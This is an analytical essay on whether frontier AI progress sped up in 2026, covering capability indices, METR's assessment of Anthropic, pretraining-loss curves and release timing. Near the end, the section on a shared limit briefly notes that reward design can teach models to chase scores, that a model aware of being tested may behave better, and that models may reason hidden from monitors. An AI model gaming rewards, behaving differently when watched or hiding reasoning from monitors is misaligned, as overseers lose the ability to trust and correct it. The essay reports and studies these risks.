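| Where the line bends | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

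The ratios differ so much because the steeper part of the line covers four and a half months in the first row and only two in the second. If a new model scores six points above the old line, those points add 16 points a year to the slope when spread over four and a half months, and 36 when spread over two. The ratio of 4.3 therefore provides little information beyond the fact that one model scored well above the line.

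The size of the jump in months is easier to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it fitted a single line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos was 5.8 points above it:

5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the same trend line, or less than a month ahead. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). At the end of May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had not overtaken Mythos either.

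Mythos's score is quite uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure its ability. Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos were large. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend when it came out. It concluded that the trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and the method.

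### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

The five-month figure compares Mythos only with earlier Claude models. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, compares it with public models from all developers. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for Mythos, so the analysis estimated one from published benchmark results:

| Measure | Compared with | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
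| AECI | Earlier Claude models | 5 to 7 | Not given |
| ECI, from Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks | All developers | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| ECI, with SWE-bench Pro and other tests added | All developers | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| AECI converted to ECI | All developers | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Several cybersecurity tests combined | All developers | 0.75 | Up to 2.6 |

Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's lower starting point. Opus 4.6 had an ECI of 155.2, and the two direct estimates for Mythos are 160.35 and 161.5, so Anthropic's best score rose by five or six points in two months. At the industry's rate of roughly 14 points a year, that would take about five months. But these numbers also imply that Opus 4.6 was a month or two behind the industry's trend when it came out, so part of Mythos's gain only closed that gap.

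The leads over the industry may also be overstated, because the analysis dated Mythos from its announcement but every other model from its general release. Dating Mythos from its general release would shorten its lead by one month for each month it stayed unavailable to the public after the announcement.

### What could have caused the jump

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that they had made the advances without much help from AI. This is the most direct evidence on the cause, but the public can't check it because Anthropic shared further details only with outside reviewers. The explanation also has to fit with Opus 4.7, which was released nine days later. If Anthropic had found a generally better way to train models, one would expect Opus 4.7 to benefit too, unless most of its training had happened earlier.

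A simpler explanation for the difference between the two is that Mythos was a larger model. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered an unusually large training run one of the two most plausible explanations, the other being a fluke or Anthropic catching up. In the newsletter essay *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's position near the old trend line as further evidence that size had put Mythos above it. Price is only a loose guide to size, since a company can also charge more for a scarce product. Size and human research could also both explain the difference, because training a much larger model well may have required new research.

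A much larger model can be far above the trend over time and still be on the trend for computing power. Later models then fall back toward the earlier trend over time unless the company can keep increasing their size that fast.

Catching up with rivals explains why the jump looks smaller across the industry, but not how Anthropic made it. Matching a competitor's model still takes better methods or more computing power, though smaller gains in both may be enough once others have shown what works.

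It is harder to tell how much Anthropic's choice of tests mattered. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI are internal, and a developer naturally works on whatever it measures every day, but nobody has shown that Anthropic tuned Mythos to these tests. Todd guesses that the AECI contains more programming and long tasks than the ECI. If so, the larger jump on the AECI could reflect a real strength of Mythos.

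There are more specific doubts about SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 software problems. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of them. A model that solved all the others and none of those 82 would score 83.6%. Mythos scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that it may have memorised some of the solutions. Anthropic tested for this and concluded that memorisation was not the main cause of the improvement. Mythos also did well on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of problems, where it was about three months ahead of trend. Leaving SWE-bench Verified out lowers the higher ECI estimate by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress, so even if memorisation explained the whole result on that test, it would account for a small part of the jump.

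The most consequential explanation for the jump is that AI had started to speed up AI research. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos made them four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain.

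Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about both numbers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed that AI was really making the staff's work about 1.55 times as fast, but thought that a true fourfold gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast. We can compare the two views by assuming a simple relation between the productivity gain u and the pace of progress:

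pace of progress = u^e

Anthropic estimates that a 40-fold gain doubles the speed of progress (2 = 40^e), which gives an e of about 0.19. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain makes progress 1.75 times as fast (1.75 = 4^e), which gives an e of about 0.40. With Anthropic's e, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 times as fast. With Greenblatt's, a 1.55-fold gain would make it 1.2 times as fast.

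On either view, AI is unlikely to have been the main cause of the April jump, because only earlier models were available to help build Mythos. Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos widely available to its staff on 24 February. According to Todd, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers earlier that month was that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. With Greenblatt's value of e, that would make progress about a third faster. Six months at that pace would add two months of progress, which is less than half of the jump, and Opus 4.6 did not exist for most of those six months.

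Surveys like these are weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of its models provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but it was smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

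This evidence suggests that a larger model and human research were the main causes of the April jump, and that catching up played some part and AI contributed modestly at most.

### Completing a 32-step attack

The most publicised evidence of a leap came from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, ending in full control of the network. The Decoder reported the institute's estimate that human experts would need around 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

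No earlier model had finished, so the share of attacks completed jumped from zero to 30% with Mythos. The partial results look much less sudden. Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts, according to *How good is Mythos?*, and Mythos was only slightly ahead of trend on the average number of steps completed.

As with the digits of a long sum, the chances of success at each step multiply. Here is what would happen if all 32 steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt:

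| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of at least one full completion in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 30% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% | Over 99% |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% success per step completes only five more steps on average and still almost never finishes the attack. Improving from 90% to 98% lets it finish about half the time. The last column also shows that luck affects which model finishes first. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps has about a 30% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, so a model somewhat weaker than Mythos could have been the first to complete the attack.

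Real steps differ in difficulty, and a single hard one can block every attempt. If such a step held back the earlier models, a sudden rise in completions could reflect a sudden gain on that step. The published averages don't rule this out. The token limit also matters, because Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit. With a larger limit, an older model might have been the first to finish.

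Within weeks of the announcement of Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos completed it in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In the simple model above, going from three completions to six means that the success rate per step rose from about 96% to 98%. With only ten attempts each, the difference could also be due to chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second, harder simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

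The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The institute tested the model in two simulations, neither of which had active defenders, so it could not tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended network.

The jump was larger on some other tests. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this task into a formal test, without some of the browser's usual protections, and Mythos succeeded reliably. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, even though the runs began from many different starting points. This means a model can go from failing nearly every run to passing most of them by learning to exploit just two flaws. But those flaws explain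 only part of the rise, because Mythos still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed them.

Epoch AI notes that sceptics used GPT-5.5's similar scores to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. The sceptics' argument is convincing against the claim that Mythos was far ahead of the rest of the industry, but weaker against the claim that models had become much more dangerous, since two companies may have built models that dangerous within weeks of each other.

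### METR's assessment in November

Later models helped show whether Anthropic's progress had jumped once or had become permanently faster. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to assess how much AI was accelerating its research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic had calculated in April with the bend at Opus 4.5, and far below 4.3. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified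 tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but suspected that other factors had mattered in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need in order to check the 80% figure. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

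METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Mythos could still have been larger than its predecessors. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of LessWrong posts, suggests that Mythos may have used as much compute as the long-run trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. That would explain why Mythos was so much better than Opus 4.7 without any change in the growth rate of compute.

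The unreleased models provide the best evidence for a trend break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change of pace afterwards. The unreleased models' scores don't fit that pattern. Including the latest of them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The scores fit a mixture of a jump and a steeper trend quite well. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one. In this version, part of the gain from Mythos is a one-off step, whereas a single bend with no jump would make the whole gain part of the new slope. There are too few models, and the error bars are too wide, to tell which is right. The difference matters for forecasts because a one-off step doesn't make the next year's progress any faster.

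### The reasoning speed-up arriving late

METR also noted, as a possible source of error, that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. A sceptic could argue that Anthropic got the benefits of reasoning models later than its rivals, since the industry's record scores on the ECI began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025.

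If Anthropic and the industry have recently been improving at the same rate, the two ratios imply that the industry previously improved about 1.36 times as fast as Anthropic (1.9 ÷ 1.4). Anthropic's acceleration would then be a factor of 1.36 from catching up, multiplied by a factor of 1.4 shared with the rest of the industry. The sceptic would be right about almost half of the acceleration, but the industry as a whole would still have sped up.

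The timing also fits the late-arrival explanation poorly. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after OpenAI's o1-preview and eight months before the start of METR's faster period. Anthropic's earlier rate of 14 to 16 points a year on the AECI was already about as high as the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models on the ECI. The two scales differ, but not enough to suggest that Anthropic had missed the earlier speed-up altogether. METR offers another explanation for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, which is that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. So late arrival is a good reason to doubt that progress has fully doubled, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has sped up.

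The opposite view, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), is that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Since July, Anthropic's policy has defined dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads METR's results as meeting this definition. METR's interval includes values below and above 2, so whether the results meet it depends on how one treats the uncertainty.

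Cotra also estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Growth in effective compute is the sum of growth in training compute and growth from better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit. If training compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four, so progress on methods has to be three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

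Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times with internal models, slightly above Cotra's estimate. With the two values of e above, a 12-fold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast under Anthropic's April assumptions and 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's. Even the lower figure would be a substantial acceleration, but it depends on self-reports, which Greenblatt thought in April were too high by more than a factor of two.

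Some of the people METR interviewed also favoured explanations other than AI. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as a major factor, and that another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic had redacted.

METR came closer to Cotra's view in its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

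### How much notice the earlier curve gave

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a forecaster extending the trend in the company's own models would have expected a score as high as Mythos's in about September, seven months later. Anthropic announced Mythos after two months, and its staff were using an early version after 19 days. A forecaster using the industry-wide trend would have been wrong by only a month or two.

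Neither curve measured hacking ability separately, but tests of that ability did give some warning. According to The Decoder, no model could solve the AI Security Institute's expert-level security tasks before April 2025. An overseer who began preparing as soon as models started to solve them would have had at most ten months before Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos.

Opus 4.6's 28 steps were a much more specific sign that a full network attack was close. But if the early version of Mythos could already complete the attack, even an overseer who tested Opus 4.6 on its release day would have had less than three weeks' warning before that version was in use.

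## OpenAI's pretraining loss: metrics that disagree about a trend break

Capability indices score finished models, so a rise can come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better tools. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, covers pretraining alone. It gives the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. The loss barely moved for three years and then fell steeply in 2026, but the broad capability indices did not speed up to match.

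### The published curve

OpenAI tested every model on the same set of code, which came from its own codebase and which it had held out of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, sets some of the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss of its base model | AECI |
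|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | Not known |

A loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means about 47%. This difference compounds over a long text, so GPT-6.2 Astra gives a typical hundred-token stretch of this code about 1.6 million times the probability that GPT-4o gave it.

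Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published losses for METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR puts the ratio between roughly four and ten. Because the two lines have to meet, any one-off drop in loss would appear as a steeper slope.

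### Catching up, AI's help, or a faulty measurement

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up. By this account OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its research continued and its stock of computing power grew. Around March 2026 it had a model codenamed Spud, which its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then train larger models in quick succession. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra shares its pretraining with the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. That would leave five or six months between Spud and the later base model, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four. gw doesn't claim to have proved any of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

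The size of the bend supports gw. Suppose that loss follows the curve OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4, L = aC^b + c, where C is now effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better methods. If C grows by a constant factor each year, the part of the loss above c shrinks by a constant percentage, so the yearly fall should get smaller. For the fall to become 7.1 times as fast at one moment, the logarithm of C has to start growing 7.1 times as fast, whatever the values of a, b and c:

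new yearly growth factor = (old yearly growth factor)^7.1

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly better methods alone raise effective compute, all roughly threefold or fourfold a year. If OpenAI's base models had been improving threefold a year before the break, they would have had to improve about 2,400-fold a year after it, which isn't believable. If they had been improving only 1.4-fold a year, the new rate would be about elevenfold, which is ordinary for a company that is also spending more on each run. The sevenfold ratio is therefore probably due more to slow improvement in OpenAI's base models before 2026 than to fast improvement since.

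AI's help with research is harder to assess. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, at least for the start of the bend, because a model released in February or March 2026 depended on research from 2025, when AI was less useful to researchers. AI could have contributed more to the models that followed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, but this forecast doesn't show that such a burst had already started.

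A faulty measurement could also bend the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions several worries, including the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. A small test set matters less for comparing models than for a single score, because every model predicted the same code and an unusually hard file would raise all the losses together.

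OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 225. If one tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90, and if another splits it into 240, the loss per token is 0.94, although the model predicts the file equally well. A change of that size in 2024 would have hidden some of the earlier progress. Correcting for it would raise the old slope from 0.022 to about 0.033 and cut the ratio from seven to about five. It would not remove a bend in 2026, unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

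Ord's more specific objection is that developers now train their models more heavily on code, which would lower the loss on a test made of code without making the models better at everything else. Patel and Han (2026) give good reason to take this seriously. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models using methods and texts from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. They compared the models on benchmarks instead of loss, because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts.

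The best evidence against Ord's objection comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models. The test material was code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and it made little difference which one Ivanov used to predict ability. But OpenAI's test is narrower, because it uses only one company's code. If OpenAI's models wrote part of that code, their successors might also predict it unusually well.

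The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | OpenAI's loss in 2027 | Loss plotted against training compute | Loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Keeps falling by at least 0.156 a year | New models beat the old curve by a growing margin | Bends in 2026 |
| Delayed work arrived at once | Falls more slowly once OpenAI has caught up | Larger runs and a one-off gain in efficiency explain the drop | Bends in 2026 |
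| The measurement is faulty | Could do either | New models beat the old curve, but only on this code | Bends much less or not at all |

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing more data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the improvement came from bigger runs and how much from better methods.

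### Anthropic's curve

A partial check came twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the same kind of record for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 reports:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss of its base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | Not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | Not given |
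| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore don't mean that its models are better. The ratio between two slopes on one curve doesn't depend on the units.

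Between Claude 1 and Mythos, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. Between Mythos and the unreleased November model, it fell about twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year. This comparison slightly overstates the change, because the later period ends with a model Anthropic hasn't released, while the earlier one includes only models it has announced.

Loss therefore improved faster at both companies in 2026, but the speedup was much smaller at Anthropic. Neither a fault in OpenAI's test nor a backlog at OpenAI can explain Anthropic's speedup. Some common cause, such as larger training runs or help from AI, may have roughly doubled the pace at both. If OpenAI's backlog multiplied its pace by another three or four, that would give the sevenfold figure. This division is rough, but it fits both curves better than any one of the three explanations alone.

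### Why the indices did not bend with it

OpenAI's scores on the AECI rose faster while its loss was flat than they did afterwards:

| Models compared | Months | Fall in loss | Rise in AECI | AECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 11 | 0.002 | 22 | 24 |
| o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 19 | 0.141 | 27.4 | 17 |

The longer period includes about ten months before the loss began to fall quickly, so these rates can't show exactly what happened at the break, but they do show that the index and the loss can move almost independently. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, and much of the 22-point difference in their index scores came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, but the later model scored 10.5 points higher after eight months, about as fast as Anthropic's index was rising in general.

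Each kind of metric therefore changed pace when a different part of training improved. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's own ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was flat that year because the new training came after pretraining. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion from the tiny difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

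This doesn't explain why the index failed to speed up again once pretraining improved. Suppose that a share s of OpenAI's earlier progress on an index came from falling loss, and the rest from everything else. If loss then falls 7.1 times as fast and the rest continues at the old pace:

new pace ÷ old pace = (1 − s) + 7.1 × s

Ivanov's results suggest that s is 48%, at least among open-weight models. In a linear fit, the models' ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so that is 52% of their gain, leaving 48% for falling loss. With s at that level, ECI growth should have sped up almost fourfold, and even with s at 10% it should have sped up by 60%. METR found no speed-up in the ECI comparable to the one in loss.

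A given fall in loss may now add less to the index. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, or 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss 0.141 lower than o3 and scored 27.4 points higher. That would be only 1.9 points for each 0.01 if the lower loss explained the whole gain, and reinforcement learning must have contributed some of it. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also differed in their later training.

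METR proposed a more specific explanation in a note published on 5 December, which the Swedish technology site Techkoll describes in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Such differences could explain why OpenAI's loss shows a trend break while the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, do not. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

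The metrics could disagree because loss measures how well a model predicts each token without a chance to reason first, while an index usually scores a model after it has written thousands of tokens. For example, if better base models added 2 points to the index in 2025 and better use of extra tokens added 12, and the two contributions were 12 and 2 in 2026, the index would rise by 14 points in both years even though the base models' contribution had grown sixfold. If this explanation is right, tests that make models answer immediately should show a bend in 2026. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, which is some evidence for this explanation.

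The indices may also have missed a real acceleration. Many of their benchmarks are close to saturation, and an index that barely distinguishes the best models can't clearly show that they are improving faster. Loss is less affected by this problem, though it must also level off eventually.

### The argument over a shared limit

Pachocki published the losses to support a proposal that developers each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not train past a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki argues that training a good predictor creates most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mostly harness it. Pachocki describes such a predictor as a compressor, because an ideal encoding uses fewer bits for tokens that the model expects. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 163 kilobytes to store at GPT-4o's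 loss, and about 137 at GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Loss also has practical advantages. It summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and may reveal progress that no existing test covers. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. They can estimate how much computation a run will use before training starts, but better methods are making that number a poorer guide to ability. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in the main AI safety laws of California and New York.

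Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5, which has an AECI of 137, but allowed o3, which has 149. Ivanov's fit suggests that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, because the remaining 52% of progress would continue. This assumes that open-weight models are a fair guide to the leading ones, which Ivanov doubts.

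Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse than it is. It could change how training winds down, add other objectives to next-token prediction, or format the test text differently from the training text. These changes needn't make the product worse, and customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some of the test text, so its loss is infinite however capable it is. Lowering an ECI score is harder, since the company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

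Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap would push developers towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic compared four models that went through later training at about the same time, using automated tests of misaligned behaviour in which lower scores are better. The scores were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is thin evidence, because the effect of size can't be separated from other differences among four models from one company. Kaplan also concedes that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

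OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the models used as monitors to improve too. Neither company has shown which risk is larger. Pachocki and Kaplan differ less in their practical proposals. Pachocki wanted loss to be one of several measurements. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning alongside an index of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

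The disagreement about the bend matters for any limit of this kind. If developers had agreed in November 2026 to stop at 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, OpenAI would reach that limit from the unreleased model's 0.732 in two and a half months at the new rate, or in about seventeen months at the old one.

### Loss as a warning of a particular danger

Pretraining loss would have given no useful warning of the danger that OpenAI took most seriously in 2025. In July of that year, with the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI began treating its models as able to help novices create biological threats. Its base models had hardly improved since GPT-4, more than two years earlier. The ability came mostly from reinforcement learning and tools.

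A fall in loss is also hard to translate into specific abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky responding to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis. Du and colleagues found that some exam scores start to rise at a particular loss, though the value depended on the text they trained on. They located this threshold by testing models on both sides of it, which can't be done for a danger that no model yet poses.

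Loss is more useful as a general warning. When it falls much faster than before, a developer has good reason to expect new abilities of some kind and to test for many of them before starting reinforcement learning. OpenAI could have concluded this from its own measurements in the spring of 2026, but the public didn't see them until November, about nine months after the break.

For a specific danger, a developer could measure loss on text that requires the dangerous skill, such as an expert's written solution to a hard security problem. Earlier work found that loss on expert solutions predicts the ranking of reasoning models much better than loss on general web text. The developer would still need to check the measure against finished models, because two models with the same base can differ by as much as GPT-4o and o3.

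## Release dates and unreleased models

Outsiders learn of progress late on other metrics too, because they can normally test a model only after its developer releases it. Even if a developer's models improve steadily, outsiders will see no progress for months and then a sudden jump.

### How release dates distort a trend

If a developer improves its models at a constant rate and releases each one as soon as it is ready, the size of each step is:

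step height = slope × time between releases

On Anthropic's index, the AECI, 15 points a year is about the company's pace before late 2025, and 24 is close to its pace in the second half of 2026:

| Time between releases | Step at 15 points a year | Step at 24 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 months | 2.5 | 4 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 12 |
| 12 months | 15 | 24 |

A six-month wait between releases produces a step of 7.5 points even at the slower rate. That is more than the 5.8 points by which Claude Mythos Preview exceeded its trend, but it would not count as a jump, because the trend line already includes the time since the last release. Anyone who compares a new model only with the one before it can't tell a jump from a long wait.

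A fixed delay between finishing a model and releasing it moves every jump in capability to a later date without changing its size, but a changing delay distorts the slope of the trend. If a developer gaining 15 points a year lengthens its delay from one month to four over a year, the public sees nine months of progress in that year, or 11.25 points. If the developer later cuts the delay back to one month over a year, the public sees 15 months of progress in that year, or 18.75 points. A change in the length of safety testing can therefore look like a change in the pace of research.

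The time between two releases can also be a poor measure of how long the later model took to develop. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on LessWrong, raises the concern that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos. But Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, so it must have been developing both at once. Dividing the gain by two months, or by 19 days, therefore doesn't measure the speed of Anthropic's research.

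More frequent releases can make progress seem to speed up. Suppose a developer's models improve steadily by 15 points a year, and the developer releases one every six months in the first year and every two months in the second. An analyst records the score of the best public model each day and averages the scores for each year. In the first year the score is 0 for six months and 7.5 for the next six, an average of 3.75. In the second year it rises from 15 to 27.5 in equal steps, an average of 21.25. The analyst sees a gain of 17.5 points between the two years, 17% more than the true gain of 15, because the public models are on average less out of date in the second year.

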